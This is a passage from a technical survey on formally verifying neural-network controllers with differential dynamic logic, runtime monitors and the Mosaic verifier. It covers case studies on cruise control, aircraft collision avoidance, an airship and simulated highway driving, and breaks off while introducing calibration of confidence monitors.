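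The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well below the 100 milliseconds between measurements, but the theorem requires every check to finish in time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks near the certificate's boundary may take longer because the monitor may have to examine many pieces, and that a fail-safe may then also react too late. The lookahead region also depends on the plant model. If a thruster fails in a way the model excludes, the satellite can leave the region without any alarm, so a model monitor would still be necessary.

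### What the proofs offer a runtime monitor

Reachable sets and certificates both assume that the real plant behaves like the model, and reachset conformance can provide evidence for this from recordings. A monitor can also check measurements against either one. For the tank with the two-second cycle, the exact reachable set after the first cycle is 7 to 7.5 litres, so a reading of 7.7 shows that something has deviated from the model. A reading of 7.2 does not prove that the plant has followed the model, since a tank that started at 6 litres should hold exactly 7. The tank is still safe for the rest of the analysed time if it follows the model from then on, because the proof covers every state in the enclosure.

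With a barrier certificate, the monitor can test whether B(x) ≤ 0. In the tank example, this test raises an alarm when the level exceeds 9 litres, one litre before an overflow. Like any test of an invariant, it can fail to detect that the model is wrong. A controller monitor examines a control decision before the plant responds to it, which neither test does.

| Approach | Time covered | Assumptions about the plant | Main source of error | What a monitor can check |
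|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | A stated time, usually seconds | The equations and disturbance bounds hold | Enclosures grow from cycle to cycle | Whether the measured state lies in the enclosure for that moment |
| Barrier certificate verified in advance | Unlimited | The equations hold in the verified region, with the same control timing | The search may miss a certificate or the solver may run out of time | Whether B(x) ≤ 0 |
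| Neural certificate checked during operation | The lookahead horizon, renewed with each measurement | The model and the input limits enclose the near future | Large lookahead regions cause false alarms | Whether the certificate's conditions hold in the region ahead |
| Control envelope with ModelPlex monitors | Unlimited, while all checks pass | The model monitor tests the model at each step | The envelope may forbid safe actions | Whether the last step fits the model and the envelope allows the next action |

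## Proving that a neural network always satisfies its controller monitor

The controller monitor is a formula about a state and the action chosen in it, so engineers can evaluate it before the system runs. If they prove that a network's output satisfies the formula in every state inside the invariant, the monitor would never raise an alarm, and the network can run without it. Teuber and colleagues call this approach VerSAILLE, for "Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes". Because the dL proof covers unlimited time and does not depend on the network, the analysis of the network only has to cover a single decision. It does not follow the plant through time, so errors cannot build up from cycle to cycle as they do in reachability analysis.

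### The argument and its premises

1. The envelope is safe: φ → [(ctrl; plant)∗]ψ is valid, and J is an invariant that proves it.
2. In every state that satisfies J, the network's output passes the controller monitor.
3. Therefore the loop in which the network replaces ctrl, started in a state that satisfies φ, is safe for any number of cycles.

The proof is again by induction over the cycles. If J holds when a cycle begins, then by the second premise the network's decision passes the monitor, so by the controller monitor's theorem, J still holds when the modelled cycle ends.

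After retraining, engineers have to prove only the second premise again. A program called a network verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an input for which

J ∧ ¬(controller monitor)

is true. If it proves that there is none, the second premise holds. The network may behave badly outside J, because the system never gets there. Without this restriction hardly any network would pass, since there is often no safe action left once the invariant has failed.

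### The nondeterministic mirror

The conclusion of the argument is a statement about a loop that contains a network, but dL formulas can only refer to hybrid programs. Teuber and colleagues therefore define a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network and call it the nondeterministic mirror. If the network sets one variable v, its mirror is

v⁺ := ∗; ?κ; v := v⁺

Here κ is a formula that is true exactly when v⁺ is the network's output in the current state. The program picks an arbitrary number, discards the run unless that number is the network's output, and then assigns it to v. Only one run remains, so the program's result is deterministic even though it makes a nondeterministic choice.

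Writing κ is straightforward because a network consists of weighted sums and activation functions. The sums are already arithmetic. A ReLU neuron with input z and output r becomes

(z ≥ 0 ∧ r = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ r = 0)

and an existential quantifier hides each intermediate value. The theorem also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, whose derivatives are polynomials in the functions themselves. If the activation functions consist of polynomial pieces, as ReLU does, an algorithm can in principle always decide whether the second premise holds.

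The mirror of a network gives the safety claim about that network a precise meaning in dL. The theorem then reduces the claim to the verifier's search for a counterexample, so nobody has to analyze the mirror of a large network in KeYmaera X.

### A car with a single neuron

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a deliberately unrealistic car. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds, and must keep the position p positive. The plant is p′ = v, and the envelope allows any velocity with p + T·v > 0. For T = 1 second, the second premise becomes

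p > 0 → p + v⁺ > 0

A network with one neuron could compute v⁺ = −0.5·ReLU(p). For positive p, p + v⁺ = 0.5p, which is also positive. The network therefore satisfies its controller monitor, so the car never reaches zero. It covers at most half the remaining distance in each cycle.

Now suppose the trained network has an added bias of −0.1, so that v⁺ = −0.5·ReLU(p) − 0.1. For positive p, p + v⁺ = 0.5p − 0.1, which is positive only if p > 0.2. The network therefore fails exactly when 0 < p ≤ 0.2. At 0.2 metres, for example, it chooses a velocity of −0.2 and the car reaches zero one second later.

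Only 2% of positions between zero and 10 metres are unsafe, so a test with randomly chosen positions could easily miss them. But the network steers the car towards them from every starting point. If the car starts at 10 metres and the network acts once per second, the first five decisions pass the monitor and bring the car to about 0.12 metres, and the sixth takes it past zero.

The result also suggests that engineers can repair the controller by keeping the network for positions above 0.2 metres and setting the velocity to zero everywhere else. A velocity of zero passes the monitor at every positive position, so the combined controller satisfies the second premise.

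### Why ordinary network verifiers are not enough

Most current network verifiers could handle this car because its condition is linear. Each query to a verifier must consist of a list of linear inequalities describing a region of inputs and one or more such lists describing forbidden outputs. The verifier then determines whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output.

The cruise control model of Teuber and colleagues doesn't fit this format. Its invariant requires that the gap p to the car in front be positive and satisfy

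p ≥ v²/(2B)

where v is the closing speed and B is the strongest braking. The right-hand side is the braking distance and contains a square. The monitor is a mixture of "and" and "or": the network may brake fully, or keep its speed if one condition holds, or choose another acceleration if a more complicated set of conditions holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a related gap. For networks that act as feedback controllers, specifications have to include continuous variables and differential equations, which the usual symbolic specifications lack.

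Two obvious workarounds fail. The first is to give the whole problem, including the network, to a general solver for nonlinear arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues tried six solvers on a cruise control network of 256 neurons. Three ran for 12 hours without a result, one ran out of memory and two returned "unknown". The second is to split the formula into every possible combination of its conditions and check each one. For one of the collision avoidance networks described below, this could produce up to 39 trillion combinations.

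### How Mosaic finds every unsafe region

Teuber and colleagues developed the Mosaic algorithm for such formulas. Their implementation, first called N³V and later NCubeV, handles ReLU networks. Mosaic works in four steps.

Mosaic keeps each nonlinear condition and adds linear conditions that imply it or follow from it. Suppose B is 100 and the closing speed v is between 0 and 100, so the exact condition on the gap p is p ≥ v²/200. For speeds up to 50, any gap of at least 12.5 satisfies it. For speeds above 50, any gap of at least 50 satisfies it and any gap below 12.5 violates it. With a gap of 20 and a speed of 80, the linear bounds don't determine whether the exact condition holds, although it is false because the car needs a gap of 32. Narrower speed bands would leave fewer such cases but create more regions to check.

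Mosaic divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions. It uses a logic solver to find consistent combinations of the linear input conditions, and each combination describes one region. Mosaic then collects all the forbidden outputs for a region into a single query, so the verifier computes the network's outputs there only once. This gives 20 queries instead of 86 for cruise control, and about 19,000 for the collision avoidance network with 39 trillion combinations.

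An ordinary verifier, nnenum, searches each region and lists every part where the network may produce a forbidden output. Within each part, the network behaves like a single linear function.

Mosaic removes false alarms, which are listed parts that appear only because the linear bounds are imprecise. It substitutes the linear function for the network in the original formula and uses a solver to check whether a real counterexample remains. The resulting formula contains only the inputs, so its size does not depend on the number of neurons.

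The car with the faulty bias illustrates the last step. For positive p, its network is the linear function −0.5p − 0.1. Substituting this into the negated monitor gives p − 0.5p − 0.1 ≤ 0, which simplifies to p ≤ 0.2, and these are exactly the unsafe positions.

Mosaic is sound and complete within the stated ranges of inputs and outputs, meaning that it reports a network as unsafe if and only if some input in those ranges violates the formula. When a network fails, the tool can list all the unsafe regions, which engineers can use to retrain the network or decide where a fallback must take over.

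### Cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise control networks by reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and one with four such layers. They set maximum acceleration and maximum braking to 100 and the control cycle to 0.1 seconds, and analysed gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. With the coarsest bounds, the analysis took 47 seconds for the smaller network and 87 seconds for the larger. Finer bounds sometimes made the analysis faster and sometimes slower.

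The larger network was unsafe for about 3% of its inputs. One simulated run ended in a crash after the network made a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. The car could still have stopped, since its braking distance was about 3.1. But simply keeping its speed for one more cycle would have reduced the gap to 2.5, which is less than the braking distance, so no later decision could have prevented the crash.

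They then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except for gaps below 0.08 at relative speeds from −2 to 0.1. The tool certified the network outside this region in 124 seconds, and an emergency braking controller can take over inside it. Because braking is always within the envelope, the two controllers together satisfy the second premise.

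A harmless network can fail the check, because the check compares the network with the envelope, which may forbid some safe actions. In this case, however, the simulated crash shows that at least some of the reported regions were dangerous.

### The comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues also tried four closed-loop reachability analysis tools on the same cruise control problem, but only for 0.009% of the states.

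| Tool | Settings tried | Share of states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | 711 seconds | Safe for 0.1 seconds |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | – | No proof |
| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | – | No proof |
| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | – | No proof |
| N³V | 1 | 100% | 124 seconds | Safe for unlimited time |

The 100% in the last row ignores the small exception that the emergency brake has to cover. N³V also has a large advantage in this comparison because it starts from an envelope and an invariant already proved safe, while the other tools have to compute the plant's behavior from its differential equations. CORA and JuliaReach both proved the ARCH-COMP cruise control benchmark within a few seconds, but they struggle when the starting states extend to the edge of what is safe, where even a small overestimate includes a crash.

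In a fairer test, Teuber and colleagues used NNV to check whether the system could leave the invariant in a single cycle. Showing that it could not would also have proved safety for unlimited time. NNV accepts only linear conditions, so they had to approximate the invariant's curved boundary. An approximation larger than the invariant included states from which no controller could prevent a crash, while a smaller one left out the states near the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. With one such setting, NNV "verified" part of the original network's range even though that network had known counterexamples.

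All these results are for older versions of the tools. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of NNV that adds, among other things, a probabilistic mode for problems where exact analysis would take too long. This mode gives a different kind of guarantee, so it would not reproduce the result for unlimited time.

### Airborne collision avoidance

The largest networks in the study belong to a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. Other researchers had developed these networks as a compact replacement for a large decision strategy. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and selects one of nine advisories. The previous advisory determines which network is used. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from an earlier dL proof about the collision avoidance system ACAS X.

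The analysis covered encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, for height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet.

| Previous advisory | Result | Full analysis (hours) | Unsafe regions | First one found after (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – | – |
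| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

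In one of the unsafe cases, the network switches the pilot's advisory from climb to descend. Six seconds later, the two aircraft come dangerously close, although a different advisory would have prevented it. The number of regions doesn't show how likely such an encounter is, because the regions differ in size and real flights may rarely enter them.

A tool without Mosaic's final exact check could not have completed the proof for the "do not climb" network, because the linear bounds alone produced false counterexamples.

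The two positive results are limited in scope. A less thorough search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. Another network takes over as soon as the advisory changes, and six of the eight networks are unsafe. Like the earlier proof, the analysis also leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict", so it covers wrong instructions to the pilot but not a failure to give any instruction when one is needed.

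### Steering an airship

In the third case study, an airship has to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. Teuber and colleagues adapted the envelope from an earlier proof that treats steering as a game against the wind, then trained a network for 1.4 million steps with random gusts. The airship never crashed in a test of 30,000 steps.

Mosaic nevertheless found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The analysis took 4.1 hours and found concrete counterexamples in 72 regions. In other regions, the final check timed out after four seconds, so they may or may not contain real counterexamples. The network had learned to cope with typical wind, but certain sequences of gusts could still drive the airship into an obstacle. Such sequences are so rare in random wind that training and testing were unlikely to include them, but the envelope allows for every gust within its bounds.

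An operator who accepts a very small risk of a crash might be satisfied with the test if real gusts are as random as the simulated ones. But if gusts near a building tend to come from the same direction several times in a row, the test greatly underestimates the risk, while the verification result stays the same.

### Rounding errors and other small disturbances

VerSAILLE treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, but a processor rounds. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the check to bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation. For the one-neuron car, suppose the executed velocity may differ from the exact one by up to δ. The condition becomes

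p > 0 ∧ −δ ≤ e ≤ δ → p + v⁺ + e > 0

With δ = 0.01, the network −0.5·ReLU(p) no longer always satisfies the controller monitor. At a position of 0.01 metres it outputs −0.005, and an error of −0.01 takes the car past zero. Adding a bias of 0.05 fixes this because the car then backs away slightly when very close to zero.

That repair works only because this car can reverse. A robot that can only stop or drive towards a wall has no safe choice once it is close to the wall, since even a command to stop may produce a tiny forward movement. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the same error can recur in every cycle and slowly move the robot to the wall. So no network can satisfy the envelope with inexact numbers, even though the envelope is provably safe with exact ones.

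Teuber, Lohar and Beckert express robustness as a game in which the good Demon chooses the control actions and the bad Angel chooses the errors and the behaviour of the environment. An envelope is robust if Demon has a winning strategy. The original cruise control envelope with continuous acceleration is not robust against errors in the output, because only full braking is safe at the edge of its invariant, and even slightly weaker braking makes the system leave the invariant. They modified the envelope and proved safety under bounded errors. They found limited robustness for the collision avoidance envelope.

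Once a network passes the stricter check, another tool can assign each variable enough bits to keep the total rounding error within δ. The resulting program for specialised hardware uses efficient whole-number arithmetic and still has a guarantee that holds for unlimited time. This complements VeriPhy, which rounds a monitor's calculations conservatively but leaves the controller unverified.

### What a proof in advance replaces

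A network proved to always satisfy its controller monitor doesn't need the monitor. According to Prebet and colleagues, this is useful when there is no obvious fallback or when the controller chooses from a continuous range of actions. They also use the method to diagnose faults that a simulator doesn't reveal, and have applied it to networks for highway driving.

The main obstacle is the size of the network. In the worst case, Mosaic's running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons and conditions, and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. It did much better in practice, but the largest network it handled in 2024 had only 270 neurons. Verifiers that scale to hundreds of thousands of neurons usually check only a tiny neighbourhood of one input, whereas Mosaic has to cover every state in the invariant.

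A controller monitor doesn't have this problem, because it treats the network as a black box. Of the two approaches, only monitoring is therefore currently practical for large networks. A proof in advance is also possible only once the weights are fixed.

Both methods need a verified envelope. For cars and aircraft, engineers can often find one in the literature, and the CESAR method of Kabra and colleagues can synthesise the conditions for some models automatically. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to propose a safe control strategy in words, to be translated later into formal constraints. An unsuitable proposal does no harm as long as a theorem prover checks the resulting envelope. The proof can also be written outside dL. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover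 of Your Choice* (2026) pursues a similar combination of network and system proofs in general-purpose theorem provers.

The method also requires the network to receive the quantities in the formula, such as distance and speed. If the network received a camera image instead, the second premise would have to cover every image the camera might produce in each state. No dL formula describes that set, and an image gives the network thousands of inputs rather than two or three. Engineers can put an object detector in front of a small verified network, but the proof then depends on the detector's error bound, as it did for the agents that learn from images.

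Another assumption is that inputs stay within the range the network was trained on. Networks are often unreliable outside that range, so Teuber and colleagues add a test to the plant that discards every run in which a value leaves it. The cruise control proof therefore doesn't cover a car that drops back to a gap of 120. The network might then accelerate the car, which could return to a gap of 100 with a closing speed of 150 and be unable to stop in time, because it would need a gap of 112.5. A deployed system would have to detect that it has left the range.

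The proof does not guarantee safety if the plant departs from its model. Suppose the one-neuron car is on a slope that moves it an extra 0.2 metres towards zero every second. It starts at 1 metre and uses the network −0.5·ReLU(p), which passed the check. The network outputs −0.5, and after one second the car is at 0.3 metres instead of the predicted 0.5. The network then outputs −0.15, and the car moves to −0.05 metres. Both outputs satisfy the controller monitor, so running that monitor alongside the network would not have helped. A model monitor would have raised an alarm after the first second.

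Engineers can include such a slope in the model, as the airship's envelope includes the wind, and prove the network safe for every slope up to a stated limit. Beyond that limit, they still need a model monitor and a fallback to respond to its alarm. On this slope, if the fallback only set the velocity to zero at 0.3 metres, the car would roll past the zero position within two seconds. The fallback would have to reverse the car at 0.2 metres per second or faster.

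## A highway driving study in which model and simulator disagreed

Prebet and colleagues used most of these methods together on one system, a neural network that drives a car along a simulated highway. They proved a control envelope safe in dL, checked two networks against its controller monitor, and ran one of the networks with a monitor and with a shield. Several of their findings come from tracing where the simulator's behavior differed from their model's.

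The task came from ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods that describe systems by their states. Its case study included a written specification, the open-source driving simulator highway-env and several networks already trained in it. The main requirement was for the controlled car, called the ego car, not to collide with other cars.

### Two cars on one lane

The dL model contains two cars, the ego car and one other, on a single straight lane. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed V. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, within the limits of its engine and brakes, while the ego car acts at least once every T seconds. The ego car's braking power may vary, but it can always brake at b or more. The other car may brake at up to B, which is at least as large as b.

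Suppose the ego car drives behind at speed v, the front car has speed w, and the free gap between them is d. The gap must not be negative, and the invariant also requires

d + w²/(2B) > v²/(2b)

The right-hand side is the ego car's braking distance. The left-hand side is the room it would have if the front car braked as hard as it could from now on, which is the worst the front car can do. In any state that satisfies the invariant, the ego car may brake at b or more. It may choose another acceleration a only if enough room will be left after a full cycle:

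d + w²/(2B) > v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)·(vT + aT²/2)

The added term covers the distance travelled during the cycle and the change in braking distance.

For example, let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with T = 1 second, b = 4 and B = 5 metres per second squared. The front car can stop in 40 metres and the ego car needs 50, so the gap must exceed 10 metres. The ego car needs a gap of more than 30 metres to hold its speed for another second, and more than 54 metres to accelerate at 4 metres per second squared for that second. With a gap of 40 metres, it may hold its speed but not accelerate at that rate.

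A car that stops before the cycle ends needs a separate rule. Gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared stops a car from 2 metres per second after 0.67 metres. The formula above gives only 0.63 metres because it has the car roll backwards for the rest of the second, so the envelope uses the true stopping distance instead.

If the ego car is in front, the danger comes from behind and the fallback is to accelerate. The same reasoning applies, with top speed in place of standstill. Suppose the top speed V is 40 metres per second, both cars accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, and the ego car starts at 20 metres per second with the other car behind it at 30. The gap shrinks by 30 metres before both reach top speed, so it must start out larger than 30 metres.

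KeYmaera X proved that the cars never collide in either case, however long the trip lasts. The proof leaves the constants as symbols, so it covers any values that satisfy the stated relations. It also allows the ego car's reaction time and braking power to vary during the trip. It excludes only starting states in which a crash may be unavoidable.

### A brake command that accelerates

The envelope sets an acceleration, but the networks output scores for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second dL controller that picks three arbitrary scores, converts the highest into an acceleration and applies the same tests. They proved that, apart from the scores, every run of the new model is also a run of the old one, so the old model's safety proof also covers the new one.

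They then derived the controller monitor with ModelPlex and simplified it to a formula about the scores, positions and speeds. They used KeYmaera X to prove that the two versions are equivalent under certain assumptions, including that the software around the network turns each choice into the matching acceleration.

This assumption was false for the networks supplied with the case study. Their commands raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 metres per second, and a simple controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15, so the car still speeds up.

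A monitor that reads only the network's chosen action cannot detect this. Suppose a stationary car is 15 metres ahead of the ego car. At 10 metres per second the ego car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so the invariant holds and the monitor accepts "brake". The ego car then accelerates towards 15 metres per second, where it would need 28 metres to stop.

Prebet and colleagues therefore trained their own networks with a different simulator setting, in which the three choices set the acceleration directly. This setting takes a lowest and a highest value. If a user enters the list −5, 0, 5, the simulator spreads the available accelerations between the first two numbers, −5 and 0, so the car can never speed up.

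### The first network

The network verifier, which lists every region where a network may violate its controller monitor, took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 unsafe regions. Prebet and colleagues used a representative state from each region to look for crashes in the simulator. They found 538 crashes in the default traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. They found 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

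There are fewer crashes than regions because the envelope accounts for everything the front car might do. In the example above, if the ego car accelerates with a gap of 40 metres, it breaks the rule, but it will probably hit the front car only if that car brakes hard soon afterwards.

The network also drove the ego car from 1,000 random starting states inside the invariant, while the front car made emergency stops and the ego car's brakes delivered only the guaranteed minimum. The ego car crashed in 99.6% of these runs. Adding a controller monitor and a braking fallback prevented all crashes and raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47.

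Justified speculative control, which removes forbidden actions before the network chooses, earned the same reward as the version with the fallback, also without crashes. It held the car's speed constant in 6.3% of time steps, while the fallback version never did. The extra freedom changed the driving slightly but brought no measurable gain on this task.

The network had learned to rely on mild traffic. Cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model, designed to explain congestion, and they rarely brake hard in front of the ego car. The simulator also always gave the ego car its full braking power, although the specification allows less. Prebet and colleagues suspect that training started from only a small part of the permitted starting states. Training in such conditions gives a network little incentive to keep the distance that the specification requires.

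### The second network

Training for the second network included more dangerous situations. At least four-fifths of the training runs were meant to start inside the invariant, and in each control cycle a car began an emergency stop with 15% probability. The braking power was also fixed at 5 metres per second squared, and the network was reduced to two layers of 16 neurons, which makes the analysis faster.

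With this network, the car did not crash in any of 1,000 test runs in which the car in front braked. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from those regions' representative states produced thousands of crashes.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, braking front car | 996 | 0 |
| Time for the analysis | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
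| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The higher crash counts do not mean that the second network drives worse, because the two analyses used different conditions and, as with the collision avoidance networks, the counts do not measure how likely a dangerous state is. The second analysis included up to three further cars ahead, each assumed to be faster than the car behind it, so that the front car could always avoid a collision of its own.

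The random test can also miss failures that the analysis finds. A network that crashes once in every thousand runs has a 37% chance of completing a thousand runs without a crash. Prebet and colleagues also had to thin out the traffic to find enough starting states inside the invariant. As a result, few runs probably began close to the invariant's edge, where a single wrong choice matters most, whereas the verifier covers the edge as thoroughly as the rest.

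### Crashes caused by the simulator's time steps

Some of the crashes contradicted the theorem that braking is safe in every state inside the invariant. The ego car crashed despite making an emergency stop in 181 cases in the default traffic and in 40 cases with a braking front car.

The model and simulator disagreed because highway-env uses the Euler method, which moves the cars forward in short time steps instead of solving the differential equation exactly. In its simplest form, the method calculates the distance for each step from the speed at the start of the step, so a braking car travels slightly too far. For a car braking from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, the exact stopping distance is 40 metres, but the method gives 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 metres with a hundred. If a stationary car is 40.5 metres ahead, the ego car crashes in the simulation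 with ten steps per second but stops in time with a hundred.

Prebet and colleagues call these "Euler crashes" and found that they disappear when the steps are small enough. But in almost all of these cases, the network's own choice of action still led to a crash with the smaller steps, so the network was also at fault.

The fallback is an emergency stop, which would also have led to a crash from those 221 states in the coarse simulation. Safety under the monitor is therefore proved only for the modelled cars. The evidence for the simulated cars is that none crashed in 1,000 runs with a monitor.

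### The relaxed model monitor

In early experiments, the simulator departed from the dL model so often that a full model monitor would have failed in most states. Justified speculative control would then have left the unsafe network unrestricted most of the time.

Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced the model monitor with a test of whether the current state lies inside the invariant. They widened the speed limits in this test because the simulator occasionally produces speeds below zero or above V, which would otherwise have switched off the shield.

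The relaxed monitor still checks that the invariant holds when a cycle begins, as the controller monitor's theorem requires, but it no longer checks whether the cars behave as modelled. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 60 metres behind a stationary car, and the network chooses "brake" but the car speeds up to 15 metres per second within a second. The gap is now 47.5 metres and the car needs 28 to stop, so the invariant holds and the relaxed monitor raises no alarm. The same fault could recur in every cycle until the gap was too small for the car to stop. A full model monitor that recorded the intended deceleration would reject the first such step immediately.

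The late alarm has an advantage for a shield of this kind, because a harmless rounding error no longer leaves the network unrestricted. But an alarm now means that the car has left the invariant, so the network is free to accelerate just when braking is most urgent. A fallback that keeps braking would at least reduce the speed of impact.

Engineers could also keep the full model monitor and add the expected errors to the plant model. With ten time steps per second, one second of braking at 5 metres per second squared adds about 0.25 metres of false travel. An error bound of that size would let the monitor tolerate the simulator's arithmetic and still detect a brake command that makes the car accelerate. Engineers would then have to prove the envelope safe again with the larger margin.

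### Whether the model or the simulator was wrong

Throughout, Prebet and colleagues treat their model as correct and the simulator as faulty, because the model follows the written specification. They acknowledge that this choice is not always justified, and ask whether they should have built a different KeYmaera X model instead of changing the networks' actions.

Whether the model or the simulator is wrong depends on the mismatch. The simulator's Euler steps are wrong because real cars do not move in jumps. Either version of the brake command could describe a real car. Many cruise controls work with target speeds, so a dL model with a target speed would have been just as legitimate. Only the specification can determine which version is right, and without one, a proof about one version and a network trained on the other could both look correct.

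The mismatches also have different effects. The model excludes commands that accelerate the car when it should brake, speeds outside the permitted range and stopping distances that are too long. All of these occur in the simulator, so the safety proof no longer covers it. The model does allow the front car to brake hard at any moment, but the simulator rarely makes it do so. This mild traffic leaves the proof intact but makes the simulator a poor place to train. A test that only checks whether recorded behaviour fits the model would not detect this problem.

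Neither the proof nor the simulations provide evidence about real roads. No car in the model changes lanes, so the proof does not cover a driver who cuts in and shortens the gap. The model also limits how hard the front car can brake, which excludes a pile-up. With both cars at 20 metres per second and a gap of 35 metres, the envelope lets the ego car hold its speed because, under that limit, the front car needs at least 40 metres to stop. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the ego car has about 35 metres in which to stop and needs 50. The analysis of the networks covers only driving behind another car, and it assumes exact positions and speeds.

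### Other solutions to the case study

The conference proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (2025), contain four other solutions. In one, *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues wrap the supplied networks in an enforcer that replaces dangerous commands. The enforcer uses the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a common standard for all self-driving cars.

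This rule assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts, and then brakes. With the numbers from the first example, it requires 54 metres, exactly the gap at which the dL envelope permits full acceleration. But the enforcer applies that distance whatever action the network outputs. At 40 metres, the enforcer commands the car to slow down, while the dL envelope would let the car hold its speed.

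Bombarda and colleagues report 210 crashes in 400 runs without the enforcer and one crash in 800 runs with it. Networks rewarded for crashing caused 200 of the 210, so the figures are stronger evidence that the enforcer can restrain a controller trained to crash than that it helps an ordinary one. On a single lane, the ordinary network never crashed, even without the enforcer.

The one remaining crash happened on a three-lane highway. The simulator shows the ego car only the four nearest cars ahead, and a car in its own lane became visible too late. The simulator also hides anything more than 200 metres away, even though the safe distance can be longer. A car travelling at 40 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs the full 200 metres to stop behind a stationary car, even if it reacts instantly. The dL model has no such limit on visibility.

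The strictest version of the enforcer always kept the distance that a car at top speed would need behind a stationary car. With this version, the ordinary network covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with almost a kilometre without it. Once the front car was out of sight, the enforcer switched off, and the network slowed the car to a stop by itself. A version that also made the car speed up when the road was clear covered 1.44 kilometres without a crash.

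Their formal proof covers less than the one in dL. They used a model checker to confirm that the enforcer issues the right command for each distance, such as "slower" when the gap is too small, but they did not prove that these commands prevent collisions between moving cars. Because the enforcer works with the supplied networks, its "slower" command also appears to be the command that can increase a car's speed.

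Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, use a shield that resembles justified speculative control. The network ranks its actions, and a model checker tests them in that order until it finds one that stays safe until the next cycle. An action is safe if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, never falls below two seconds. They report that the shield prevented collisions in the simulator with little loss of efficiency.

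The two-second rule matches Japanese and United Nations guidelines, but it is not an invariant, so looking one cycle ahead may not be enough. Suppose the ego car is approaching a stationary car at 20 metres per second, is 65 metres away and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If it holds its speed for one second, it will be 45 metres away with 2.25 seconds to collision, which satisfies the rule. But even if it then brakes, the time to collision will fall below two seconds within the next cycle, so no action satisfies the rule. The car also needs 50 metres to stop, 5 more than it has. The dL envelope would have required it to brake at 65 metres, because holding its speed requires more than 70 metres.

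Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025), in *On The Road Again (Safely)*, build their own driving agent and model the other cars as an unpredictable environment. They analyse how robust the agent is when they disturb its surroundings, using statistical model checking, which estimates from many simulated runs how well a system meets a requirement. Such an estimate can include disturbances that a worst-case proof would have to exclude, but it does not rule out a crash in any particular run.

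## Estimating the probability that verification assumptions hold

The highway proof assumes exact positions and speeds, which the simulator supplied. In a real car, a camera and a neural network would have to estimate them, and the proof would need a further assumption, for example that the estimated distance is never wrong by more than half a metre. A logical monitor can allow for a bounded sensor error, but it cannot test whether the bound holds, because that would require the true distance, which the car does not have.

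The car still has some evidence about whether the assumption holds, since the image may be dark or blurred, or the last few estimates may have jumped about more than a real vehicle can. A confidence monitor uses such evidence to estimate the probability that the assumption holds given the observations so far. This is a weaker output than a verdict, and its usefulness depends on its accuracy.

### Calibration

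A confidence monitor is calibrated if the assumption holds in 90% of the cases where the monitor outputs 0.9, and likewise for its other outputs. Engineers can measure calibration wherever they know whether the assumption held, for example in a simulator. They sort the outputs into bins and compare the average output in each bin with the share of cases in that bin where the assumption held.

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 on 100 occasions and the assumption holds on 80 of them. On another 300 occasions it outputs 0.5, and the assumption holds on 165, or 55%. The monitor is overconfident by 0.1 in the first bin and underconfident by 0.05 in the second. Three measures summarise such gaps:

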